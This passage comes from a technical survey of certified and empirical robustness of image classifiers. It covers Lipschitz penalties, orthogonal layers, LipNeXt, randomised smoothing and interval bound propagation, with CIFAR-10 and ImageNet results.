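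CLIP uses the ordinary loss on clean images, so it tests the penalty without adversarial training. On MNIST, the penalty raised a small network's accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of size 2 from 25.3% to 36.2%, and its clean accuracy from 89.8% to 91.6%. With weight decay tuned to the same target, robust accuracy was 24.8%. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing pictures, the penalty raised robust accuracy from 1.9% to 14.9% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.0% to 83.1%.

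The attack was poorly suited to the ℓ2 norm. Each step moved all 784 pixels by 0.25, an ℓ2 distance of 7, and then pulled the image back to a distance of 2. An efficient ℓ2 attack would concentrate the change on the pixels that matter most, so the true robust accuracies of all the networks are probably lower than the measured ones.

### A Fourier bound for convolutions

Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues (2021) test the combined objective most directly in *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory*. Their method, AT+LipReg, uses PGD training, weight decay and a penalty of λ times the sum of the logarithms of the convolutional layers' bounds. The penalty also includes a bound for batch normalisation but leaves out the final layer.

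A convolution applies the same small filter at every position, so its matrix is a Toeplitz matrix, whose entries repeat along diagonals. Away from the edges, the filter multiplies a wave by a number that depends on the wave's frequency. The largest such multiplier is an upper bound on the spectral norm. For example, the one-dimensional filter (1, 2, 1) multiplies a wave of frequency ω by 2 + 2cos ω, which is at most 4. The exact norm is 3.41 for a signal of three values and 3.99 for one of 32, which is closer to the bound because edges matter less in longer signals.

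For a two-dimensional filter with coefficients k, the multiplier is

f(ω₁, ω₂) = Σ k(h₁, h₂) · exp(i(h₁ω₁ + h₂ω₂)),

where the sum runs over the filter's positions. A layer has one filter for each pair of output channel a and input channel b, and its bound B satisfies

B² = Σₐ [ max over ω₁, ω₂ of Σ_b |f_ab(ω₁, ω₂)|² ].

The method searches for each maximum over a 10 by 10 grid of frequencies, which is several times faster than ten rounds of power iteration.

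On 20 filters from a trained network with 32 input channels, the grid estimate averaged 98.4% of the exact norm, compared with 97.2% for power iteration. The grid estimate falls short when the grid misses the peak. For a 3-by-3 filter, the true maximum can be up to 1.25 times the largest value on the grid, so a strict bound requires multiplying that value by 1.25.

These tests used filters with a single output channel. For a layer with several, the formula adds up the worst cases of all the output channels, as if one input could produce them all at once. The largest layers in the network Araujo and colleagues trained have 640 channels. A layer of that width that copies its input has norm 1, but the formula gives a bound of √640, or about 25.3. The bound can therefore be loose for a whole layer even though it is nearly exact for each output channel.

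### What the penalty added to adversarial training

Araujo and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 for 200 epochs with ten PGD steps at 8/255. They chose λ = 0.008 from ten values. The ℓ∞ attack was PGD with 200 steps and ten random restarts, and the ℓ2 attack was a version of Carlini–Wagner limited to a fixed distance. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 0.6 | Carlini–Wagner, ℓ2 0.8 |
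|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 86.4% | 42.6% | 47.7% | 33.4% |
| Adversarial + power-iteration penalty | 78.8% | 43.4% | 52.1% | 41.9% |
| AT+LipReg | 80.8% | 45.7% | 54.7% | 43.8% |

AT+LipReg raised accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack by 3.1 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points. The gains under ℓ2 attack were larger, up to 10.4 points, which makes sense because spectral norms measure amplification in ℓ2. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under PGD rose from 19.9% to 21.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 59.1% to 55.2%.

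On ImageNet, the stronger of two penalties raised a ResNet-101's accuracy from 50.9% to 51.9% on clean images and from 11.8% to 12.3% under PGD at 0.031. Under the largest ℓ2 attack, with a budget of 3, accuracy rose from 9.9% to 12.9%.

The attacks were thorough for their time but would not meet today's standards. The ℓ∞ figures come from PGD with a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss, without a scale-free loss or a gradient-free attack. In Croce and Hein's tests, switching from the best fixed-step PGD to Auto-PGD with the DLR loss lowered average accuracy by about six points, twice the gain reported here. The Carlini–Wagner attack compares scores directly, but only under an ℓ2 budget. The figures show no sign of gradient masking, and both networks would probably lose accuracy under AutoAttack, so their ranking might stay the same, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

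The baseline is a bigger concern. The listed training settings include no early stopping, so part of the penalty's benefit may come from reducing robust overfitting, which early stopping does on its own. TRADES also had higher clean and robust accuracy, even under AutoAttack, although on a somewhat deeper network.

### Why a smaller bound need not mean more robustness

The product of layer norms can rank two networks in the wrong order. Suppose one network has two linear layers, the first multiplying its two inputs by 2 and 0.1, and the second by 0.1 and 2. Each layer has norm 2, so the bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is 4. But each layer shrinks the direction the other stretches, so the network multiplies every input by 0.2, which is its true constant. A second network, whose two layers both copy their input, has a bound and a true constant of 1. The penalty is smaller for the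 second network, even though the same perturbation changes its output five times as much.

Deep networks have the same problem on a larger scale. For the networks Finlay and colleagues tested, the product of layer norms ranged from 10¹² to 10²³, while the largest amplification measured on test images was about 14 for an undefended network. A network's true constant lies between its measured amplification and its product of layer norms.

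A network can also lower the penalty by moving amplification to a layer the penalty doesn't cover. AT+LipReg leaves out the final layer, so halving that layer's inputs and doubling its weights lowers the penalty without changing any scores. Only weight decay discourages this. Even if the penalty covered every layer, shrinking all the scores would reduce the margins as well as the Lipschitz bound.

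Tight limits on every layer restrict what the network can compute. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) illustrates this with the absolute value |x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer's weights are (1, −1) and the second's are (1, 1), so each layer has norm √2 and the product of the norms is 2, twice the Lipschitz constant of |x|.

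No other choice of weights with one hidden layer does better. Let hidden unit j have input weight wⱼ and output weight aⱼ. For large positive x, only units with positive wⱼ are active, and their products aⱼwⱼ must add up to 1. For large negative x, only units with negative wⱼ are active, and their products must add up to −1. The absolute values of all the products therefore add up to at least 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most the product of the two layers' norms. If that product is limited to 1, the network can represent at most half of |x|. According to later work by Liang and Huang, cited by Bungert and colleagues, limiting each layer can even make a network less robust.

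### Tighter estimates

LipSDP, which Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues introduced in 2019, bounds the whole network at once by using the fact that a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, nor in the opposite direction. If a unit's input changes by Δa and its output by Δz, then Δz · (Δa − Δz) is never negative. For a network with one hidden layer and a single output, LipSDP looks for the smallest ρ, together with a non-negative multiplier tⱼ for each unit, such that

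(change in output)² + 2 · Σⱼ tⱼ · Δzⱼ · (Δaⱼ − Δzⱼ) ≤ ρ · ‖Δx‖²

for all values of Δx and Δz. The sum on the left is never negative in a real network, so the output cannot change by more than √ρ · ‖Δx‖. Finding ρ is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve to its global optimum.

For the network that computes |x|, setting both multipliers to 1 gives ρ = 1, which is exact, whereas the product of norms gives 2. In general, the result is only an upper bound. Yin and Lesage-Landry (2026) note in *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It has to hold even for combinations of Δz that the network can never produce.

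The program grows with the number of units, so it is too large to solve for networks like a WideResNet. Later methods such as ECLipsE-Gen-Local split it into smaller problems, one layer at a time, and use tighter limits on each unit's slope that hold only in a neighbourhood of a particular input. For example, a ReLU that stays off throughout the neighbourhood contributes nothing there. These methods give a local bound, which can be much smaller than the global one but must be computed separately for each neighbourhood.

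Tighter estimates could also improve the penalty, but they make the training problem harder to solve. Yin and Lesage-Landry start from a trained network with one hidden layer. They fix its output weights and which units are active on each training example, which leaves a convex problem that a solver can solve exactly. The new network is never worse than the old one on the penalised training objective. On some regression datasets it was also more accurate and more robust to PGD, but the method does not apply to deep networks.

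### What the theory predicts

In *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2019) give a reason to combine the two methods. They prove a bound on the gap between training and test error under attack. The bound increases with the product of the layers' spectral norms and decreases with the margin and the square root of the number of training examples. A network with smaller norms should therefore keep more of its training robustness on new images.

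The bound gives no useful numerical guarantee for ordinary networks. With a norm product of 10¹², 50,000 training images and even a margin of 1,000, it limits the error gap only to more than four million, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound could still predict the right trend. The ImageNet results fit that prediction, since clean and robust accuracy both rose, but the CIFAR results fit less well because clean accuracy fell. Araujo and colleagues report only test accuracy, so we can't tell from their tables whether the error gap narrowed.

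Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) address a different question in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, namely whether a smooth classifier can be accurate at all. Suppose that images of class A are always at least 2r away from images of class B. Define the score

f(x) = (distance from x to B − distance from x to A) / 2r.

On any image in A, the score f is at least 1. Moving x changes each distance by at most the length of the move, so f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r. The score therefore stays positive within a distance r of the image. The same argument with the signs reversed covers class B, so the classifier is perfectly accurate and robust up to r.

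The premise seems to hold for common datasets. Yang and colleagues found the classes separated by well over twice the usual ℓ∞ budgets. Finlay and colleagues calculated that fitting the CIFAR-10 training labels requires an ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of 0.364, so the closest two training images from different classes are 2.75 apart. Half that distance is 1.37, well above RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

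However, proving that an accurate and robust classifier exists is much easier than learning one. The score above requires the distance to every possible image of each class, and using the distance to the nearest training image instead gives a poor classifier of photographs. Separation between existing images also doesn't determine the correct label for an altered image. Still, the argument shows that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is not inherent in these datasets at the usual perturbation budgets.

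In measurements on trained networks, robustness and local smoothness go together. Croce and colleagues searched for pairs of nearby inputs with very different outputs, and found that the robust models on RobustBench had smaller local Lipschitz constants than an ordinarily trained model. These figures are lower bounds, because a search can miss the steepest pair.

Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness limits how smooth a network of a given size can be. For a broad class of data distributions, if a model with p parameters fits n noisy training examples of dimension d with training error below the noise level, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order √(nd/p). Fitting n labels smoothly therefore takes about nd parameters, compared with roughly n to fit them at all. For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million, and a WideResNet-28-10 has about 36.5 million parameters, so the lower bound is about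 2, ignoring unknown factors.

This fits the observation that robust networks need to be large, but that observation is a weak test. The best networks on RobustBench trained on at least 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the number in the original training set, but the networks' size grew by much less. The law would predict a much larger Lipschitz constant if they fitted all of those labels to below the noise level, but they probably don't.

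*Does Order Matter* (2026) examines how the law relates to robustness on new data, a question Bubeck and Sellke left open. If a model has Lipschitz constant L and the attacker has an ℓ2 budget of ρ, the square root of the model's squared-error loss under attack exceeds the square root of its clean loss by at most Lρ. Suppose the noise level is 0.25, the clean training loss is 0.01 and Lρ is 0.1. The training loss under attack is then at most (0.1 + 0.1)², or 0.04. The test loss cannot fall below the noise level, so it exceeds the training loss under attack by at least 0.21. A model that fits noise smoothly will therefore look robust in training but do much worse on new data.

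The paper then derives a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d) for arbitrary data, the same order as in earlier work on the law. For functions with small loss, the bound also depends on the attacker's budget. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 50,000 to the power 1/3,072, or 1.004, and doubling the dataset would raise it by about 0.02%. This version of the law therefore puts almost no limit on how smooth a network can be at the dimension of real images.

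### Why the penalty alone gives no useful certificate

Certifying robustness requires a valid upper bound on L that is small compared with the margin. The penalties of Finlay and colleagues and of CLIP give only lower bounds. The product of the layer norms can give an upper bound, but a mild penalty leaves it far too large. For 25 layers in sequence, each with norm 1.5, the product is about 25,000, so a margin of 10 gives a certified radius of 0.0003. The usual ℓ2 budget is 0.141, and certifying it at that margin would require an average norm of at most 1.17 per layer.

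The result is worse for the WideResNet that Araujo and colleagues trained, because each of its blocks adds its input to its output. If the layers inside a block amplify changes by a factor of at most g, the block can amplify them by up to 1 + g. The product of the layer norms ignores this addition, so it is not an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Even if every g were 1, twelve blocks would give a bound of 2¹², or 4,096, and a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only 0.0017. Araujo and colleagues report improved accuracy against attacks, but no certified accuracy.

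## Networks built to have a known Lipschitz constant

A penalty discourages a large Lipschitz constant, but the trained network's constant may still be too large to certify anything. The alternative is to constrain each layer so that it cannot amplify a change in its input, whatever weights training gives it. A chain of such layers cannot amplify a change either, so the network is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its constant L is at most 1. The certified ℓ2 radius is then at least the margin divided by √2.

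Brau and colleagues compare an ordinary ResNet-56 with a 1-Lipschitz network on one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 0.07 reduced it to zero. The 1-Lipschitz network certified a radius of about 0.24, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

Most 1-Lipschitz layers store an unconstrained matrix θ and compute their weights from it with a fixed formula. The formula always gives a matrix with spectral norm at most 1, so gradient descent can adjust θ freely.

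The simplest formula divides θ by its spectral norm. If θ triples the first coordinate and halves the second, its spectral norm is 3, so the resulting layer leaves the first coordinate unchanged and multiplies the second by 1/6. The layer is 1-Lipschitz, but it shrinks the second coordinate more than that constraint requires. Ten such layers in a row would shrink a change in the second coordinate by a factor of about 60 million, and the network could hardly use that coordinate to build a margin.

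### Orthogonal layers

Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss because all their singular values are 1. A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW is the identity matrix I, and then

‖Wx‖² = xᵀWᵀWx = ‖x‖².

A layer with an orthogonal weight matrix preserves the length of every change to its input. A product of orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so for the linear layers alone, the product of their norms is the exact Lipschitz constant at any depth.

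Two common formulas start from A = θ − θᵀ, a matrix that equals minus its own transpose. Trockman and Kolter (2021) used the Cayley transform,

W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹,

and Singla and Feizi (2021) used the matrix exponential,

W = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

The Cayley transform and the exponential both give an orthogonal matrix for every θ. Suppose θ is a 2-by-2 matrix with 2 in the top right corner and 1 in the bottom left. Then A has 1 and −1 in those corners and zeros elsewhere. The Cayley transform turns A into a rotation by 90 degrees, and the exponential turns it into a rotation by 1 radian, or about 57 degrees.

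Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley transform cannot produce an orthogonal matrix that exactly reverses any direction, and that the matrix exponential cannot produce a mirror reflection. The more recent BRO layer uses I − 2θ(θᵀθ)⁻¹θᵀ, which reverses every direction in the span of θ's columns and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged.

Björck's iteration instead starts from an ordinary matrix W and repeatedly replaces it with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). The first step moves a singular value of 0.8 to 0.944, and the second moves it to 0.995. As Brau and colleagues point out, each step is the *Parseval Networks* update with β set to ½.

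Convolutions are harder to make orthogonal, because a filter with orthogonal entries does not generally give an orthogonal convolution. The Cayley layer first uses a Fourier transform to split the image into frequencies. If the filter wraps around the image's edges, the convolution multiplies the channels at each frequency by a separate small matrix. The layer uses the Cayley transform to make each of these matrices orthogonal, applies them, and then reverses the Fourier transform. Singla and Feizi's layer applies the convolution repeatedly to sum the exponential series. It stops after a few terms, so it is only approximately orthogonal. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library, collects many of these layers.

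### Near-orthogonal layers

Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal layer (AOL), from 2022, needs neither an inverse nor a series. It divides column i of θ by the square root of

Dᵢ = Σⱼ |(θᵀθ)ᵢⱼ|,

which adds the column's squared length to its overlaps with all the other columns. The resulting norm is at most 1 because, in the matrix D − θᵀθ, each diagonal entry equals the sum of the absolute values of the others in its row. Such a matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so ‖θD^(−1/2)x‖ can't exceed ‖x‖.

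When the columns are perpendicular, AOL produces an exactly orthogonal matrix, which shrinks no direction. For example, if a matrix triples one coordinate and halves the other, AOL divides its columns by 3 and 0.5 and gives the identity. When the columns overlap, as (1, 0) and (1, 1) do, the rescaled matrix has singular values 1 and 0.41, so it still shrinks some directions. Training reduces this shrinkage. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) cites experiments in which AOL layers became nearly orthogonal by the end of training.

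The SLL layer (Araujo, Havens and colleagues, 2023) uses the same D but adds the layer's input to its output:

f(x) = x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b).

Adding the input to the output of an ordinary 1-Lipschitz layer can give a Lipschitz constant as large as 2. Here the minus sign and the scaling keep the whole layer 1-Lipschitz. With a single input, θ = 1 and b = 0, the formula gives x for negative x and −x for positive x, which is −|x|.

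### ReLU and GroupSort

Orthogonal weight matrices preserve a vector's length, but ReLU can shorten it. For example, ReLU turns (3, −4), which has length 5, into (3, 0), which has length 3. The gradient shrinks in the same way during backpropagation, because a unit that outputs zero passes no gradient back. If each layer halves the gradient's squared length, about 3% of its length remains after ten layers. In an ordinary network, larger weights can compensate for this, but the 1-Lipschitz constraint rules them out. The constrained network's scores therefore change more slowly than the constraint allows, and its margins stay small.

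GroupSort, an activation function that Anil, Lucas and Grosse introduced in 2019, sorts the values within small groups instead of setting any to zero. In groups of two, it turns (−4, 3) into (3, −4). Reordering the values changes neither the length of the vector nor the length of the gradient passed back through it.

With GroupSort, two layers of norm 1 can compute |x| exactly, while with ReLU they can reach only half of |x|. The first layer maps x to (x, −x)/√2, and GroupSort sorts this into (|x|, −|x|)/√2. The second layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2, which gives |x|.

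Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with suitable limits on their weights can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof uses the ℓ∞ norm for inputs and does not carry over directly to the ℓ2 norm, which most certificates use. ReLU can also work in some architectures. The SLL layer above uses it to compute −|x| with a Lipschitz constant of 1, and Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output.

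### Losses that enlarge the margin

A 1-Lipschitz network can still have margins so small that its certificates, though valid, cover radii too small to be useful. Certifying a radius ε requires a margin greater than √2 · L · ε, which is about 0.20 for L = 1 and ε = 36/255.

Lipschitz-margin training (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) subtracts the threshold from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy loss. Suppose the correct class scores 0.50 and its closest rival 0.35. The prediction is right, but the margin of 0.15 certifies a radius of only 0.106, less than 36/255 (about 0.141). Subtracting the threshold of 0.20 lowers the correct class's score to 0.30, below its rival's, so the loss is high and training widens the margin.

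Prach and Lampert also divide the scores by a temperature t. *LiST* (2026) points out that this is equivalent to dividing the network's Lipschitz constant by t. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the certificate, but it does change the loss. With two classes and a margin of 0.5, the correct class gets 62% of the probability at t = 1 and 99.3% at t = 0.1. At a low temperature, the loss is close to zero once the margin is moderate. At a high temperature, training keeps widening margins that are already adequate, which improves certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

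GloRo (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) gets a similar effect by adding an extra class, "not certified". This class's score is the highest rival score plus √2 · L · ε, which in the example is 0.55, higher than the correct class's 0.50. The network certifies a prediction exactly when the extra class does not have the highest score. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy on the enlarged list of classes. A later version, EMMA, adjusts the required margin separately for each rival, so that training concentrates on the classes that are close.

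### LipNeXt

LipNeXt, released in January 2026, stores the orthogonal matrices themselves instead of using a formula to convert θ into weights, and updates them so that they stay orthogonal. The orthogonal matrices form a manifold, a smooth curved surface, and an ordinary gradient step would move a matrix off it. The basic update for a weight matrix X is as follows.

1. Compute the gradient G of the loss with respect to X.
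2. Compute ½(XᵀG − GᵀX), which keeps the part of the gradient that rotates X and drops the part that would stretch it.
3. Multiply by minus a small step size to get a matrix Δ.
4. Replace X with X · exp(Δ), which is orthogonal because both factors are.

The full method also averages recent gradients, as the standard Adam optimiser does.

Computing the exponential exactly would be slow, but large networks train with small steps, so Δ is small. When the square root of the sum of its squared entries is below 0.05, LipNeXt uses the approximation I + Δ + Δ²/2. For a rotation of that size in two dimensions, this stretches lengths by about two parts in ten million. Over 10,000 steps the stretching could add up to 0.2%, so LipNeXt resets every singular value to exactly 1 once per pass through the training data. Removing the resets lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 from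 73.2% to 72.3%.

This update works for matrices but not for convolution filters, so LipNeXt has no convolutions. It also avoids attention, which has no global Lipschitz constant. To combine information from neighbouring positions, it shifts a quarter of the channels by one position, a sixteenth in each of four directions, wrapping around at the edges. The other channels stay in place. A shift only reorders numbers, so it preserves length.

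Hu and colleagues argue that a single-channel filter preserves length only if it is a shift, possibly with its sign reversed. Their proof treats an inequality as an equality, and the claim fails for very small images. For example, the filter (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) preserves length on a row of three pixels that wraps around. The claim holds when the image is at least twice as wide as the filter. If such a filter had several nonzero entries, shifting a copy of it could leave only its first and last nonzero entries overlapping. Preserving length would require the product of those two entries to be zero, which is impossible because neither is zero. LipNeXt's guarantee depends only on the easier fact that shifts preserve length.

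Each block of the network rotates the channels with an orthogonal matrix, shifts some of them, rotates them back, and applies a second orthogonal matrix. It then takes the absolute value of three-quarters of the channels, which is 1-Lipschitz and keeps the gradient's length. The shifts wrap around, which hides where the edges are, so the block also adds a learned number to each position. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.0% with this design, 79.0% when every channel was shifted, and 62.2% without shifts.

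### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The first table gives Hu and colleagues' figures for clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and certified accuracy at three ℓ2 radii. LiResNet's training penalises an estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant instead of fixing the constant at 1, and BRONet uses the BRO layers described above. The generated images come from a diffusion model.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
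|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21M | No | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 136M | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236M | No | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83M | No | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68M | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64M | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256M | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
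| BRONet | 68M | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256M | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512M | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At about the same size as BRONet, LipNeXt has only 0.6 points more certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255, but 3.4 points more at 108/255. AOL and SLL have even higher certified accuracy at the largest radius, but their clean accuracy is about ten points lower. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size without adding data raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to robust overfitting. Adding generated images to the training data then raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by six points. Brau and colleagues cite measurements by Prach and Lampert in which doubling the training set added about five points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

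In the ImageNet rows for LiResNet and LipNeXt, the result at each radius comes from a separate network trained for that radius. The radius of 1 is about seven times the radius of 36/255.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean / certified at 36/255 | Clean / certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | No | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86M | No | 49.3% / 37.6% | – |
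| BRONet | 86M | Yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues claim a gain of 3 points at radius 36/255, but the BRONet trained with generated images is only half a point behind their network and has less than a twentieth of the parameters. Their gain at radius 1 is clearer, at 8 points over LiResNet.

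The LipNeXt paper claims that the network's accuracy keeps rising with size, whereas earlier designs soon levelled off. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing the depth from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width added only 0.6 percentage points.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives certificates for any classifier, without constraining its layers. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two most common answers, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse of the normal distribution function. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

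R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

For σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues explain that this radius is also a Lipschitz certificate, because averaging over the noise gives each class's Φ⁻¹(p) a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however steep the original classifier is.

Randomized smoothing estimates the class probabilities by sampling, because their true values are unknown. Delattre and Cao (2025) report in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* that this takes 10,000 to 100,000 passes per image, compared with one for a 1-Lipschitz network. Sampling also leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses 10,000 samples and allows a 0.1% chance of error. At those settings, even if every sample gets the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Adding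 more noise raises this limit but makes the images harder to classify.

However, smoothing can use large off-the-shelf models, often by removing the noise with a diffusion model before classifying. For ImageNet, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* combines a 552-million-parameter denoiser with a 305-million-parameter classifier. Delattre and Cao report certified radii of up to about 3 for smoothing and about 0.5 for Lipschitz networks. On MNIST, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 92.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.25, up from 89.8% for the best earlier method.

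The computation needed for sampling also limits how many images can be tested. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) ran certification on 250 ImageNet images, so an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about six points either way.

### Training on interval bounds

For ℓ∞ budgets, the main approach is interval bound propagation (IBP). It replaces each pixel value with the range the attacker can reach and computes the resulting range at every layer. If two inputs of 0.5 can each move by 0.1 in either direction, a unit that computes 2x₁ − x₂ must lie between 0.2 and 0.8. The prediction is certified if the correct class's lowest possible score is higher than the highest possible score of every other class. The ranges can be much too wide because IBP treats the units in a layer as independent. If two units both equal x, and x can move by ε in either direction, their difference is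 always zero, but IBP gives it a range of −2ε to 2ε.

Training can minimise the loss computed from these worst-case scores, which is an upper bound on the true worst-case loss. Networks trained only this way are easy to certify but inaccurate. More recent methods therefore mix the IBP loss with the adversarial training loss, which is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, and certify the finished network with a slower, more precise verifier. In practice, using tighter bounds during training makes the loss harder to optimise and produces worse networks.

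Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, also train the network to match the predictions of an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, their method reached 65.1% certified accuracy at 2/255 and 79.2% clean accuracy, compared with 56.0% and 67.5% for IBP alone. At 8/255, its certified accuracy was 35.8%, hardly better than IBP's 35.3%. The best result in their comparison at that radius was 40.4%, from SortNet, which is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ∞ norm. Training on generated data might raise these figures, as it does for ℓ2.

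### Why adversarially trained networks are hard to certify

In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) ran a precise verifier on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, allowing up to ten minutes per image. At a perturbation size of 2/255, accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.3%, but the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. At 8/255, the figures were 41.6% and 0.0%.

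The networks may be more robust than the low figures suggest. Exact verification has to consider whether an allowed perturbation could switch each ReLU on or off. If the bounds leave 100 ReLUs undecided, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of on and off states. Verifiers rule out many combinations at once by bounding whole groups, which works only when the bounds are tight. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the perturbed images it finds, but its objective doesn't keep the bounds tight, as IBP training does. Lipschitz certificates fail on adversarially trained networks for a similar reason, because the product of the layer norms, which bounds the Lipschitz constant, is far too large.

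In the experiments by Melis and colleagues at 8/255, a network trained for certification was 20 points less accurate on clean images than an adversarially trained network of the same design. The adversarially trained network had 73.6% clean accuracy and 42.0% under AutoAttack, but the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The network trained for certification had 53.7% clean accuracy, 36.7% under AutoAttack and 35.8% certified, so its true robust accuracy is known to within a point.

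### Converting between norms

That comparison is valid because the norm and budget are the same throughout. LipNeXt's 81.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is not comparable with the 73.7% that the leading adversarially trained network keeps under AutoAttack, because the first figure is for an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and the second is for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by the same amount gives an ℓ2 length of √3,072, or about 55.4, times that amount. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 therefore covers a change to every value of only 36/55.4, or about 0.65, brightness steps out of 255. It covers a change of one step to at most 1,296 of the values.

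An ℓ∞ perturbation within a budget of 8/255 can have an ℓ2 norm as large as 1.74, so an ℓ2 certificate would need a radius about twelve times 36/255 to cover all such perturbations. LipNeXt's certified accuracy is already down to 55.8% at three times 36/255.

ℓ∞ certificates convert just as badly. An ℓ2 attacker can put the whole change into one value, so an ℓ∞ certificate of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, less than a quarter of the usual one.

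### What the guarantee leaves out

A certificate holds for one norm and up to one radius. It covers a slightly rotated photograph only if the rotation changes the pixel values by no more than that radius, measured in that norm.

The guarantee also depends on correct arithmetic, because the proofs assume exact numbers and computers round them. Power iteration can also make the certified radius too large, because it slightly underestimates the spectral norm. Brau and colleagues describe an audit of GloRo's reference code that produced a network with certificates for 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, even though attacks found adversarial examples within that radius. They also warn that LipNeXt trains in a low-precision number format, so its constant of 1 depends on rounding throughout the process.

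A sound certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. LipNeXt's best CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 7% of clean images, and some of those wrong predictions may have margins large enough to certify. Certified accuracy excludes them, which is possible because the test images have labels. In use there are no labels, so users can't tell from a certificate whether the prediction is correct.

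A certificate is still useful on an image that may have been tampered with. Suppose the network receives an altered image and certifies its prediction for a radius of ε. If the alteration was no larger than ε, the original image lies within that radius, so the network would have given it the same answer. That answer may still be wrong, but the alteration did not cause the error.

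## What the training costs

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes into the attack, which runs again each time an image appears in a batch. Lipschitz constraints act on the weights, so most of the computation they add happens once per weight update, regardless of batch size. Robust training also needs far more images than ordinary training.

### Counting passes

Training computation can be measured in forward passes, where one forward pass computes the scores for one batch. The backward pass of ordinary training takes about as much computation as two forward passes, because it computes two gradients for each layer, one for the weights and one for the input. An ordinary update therefore takes the equivalent of about three forward passes.

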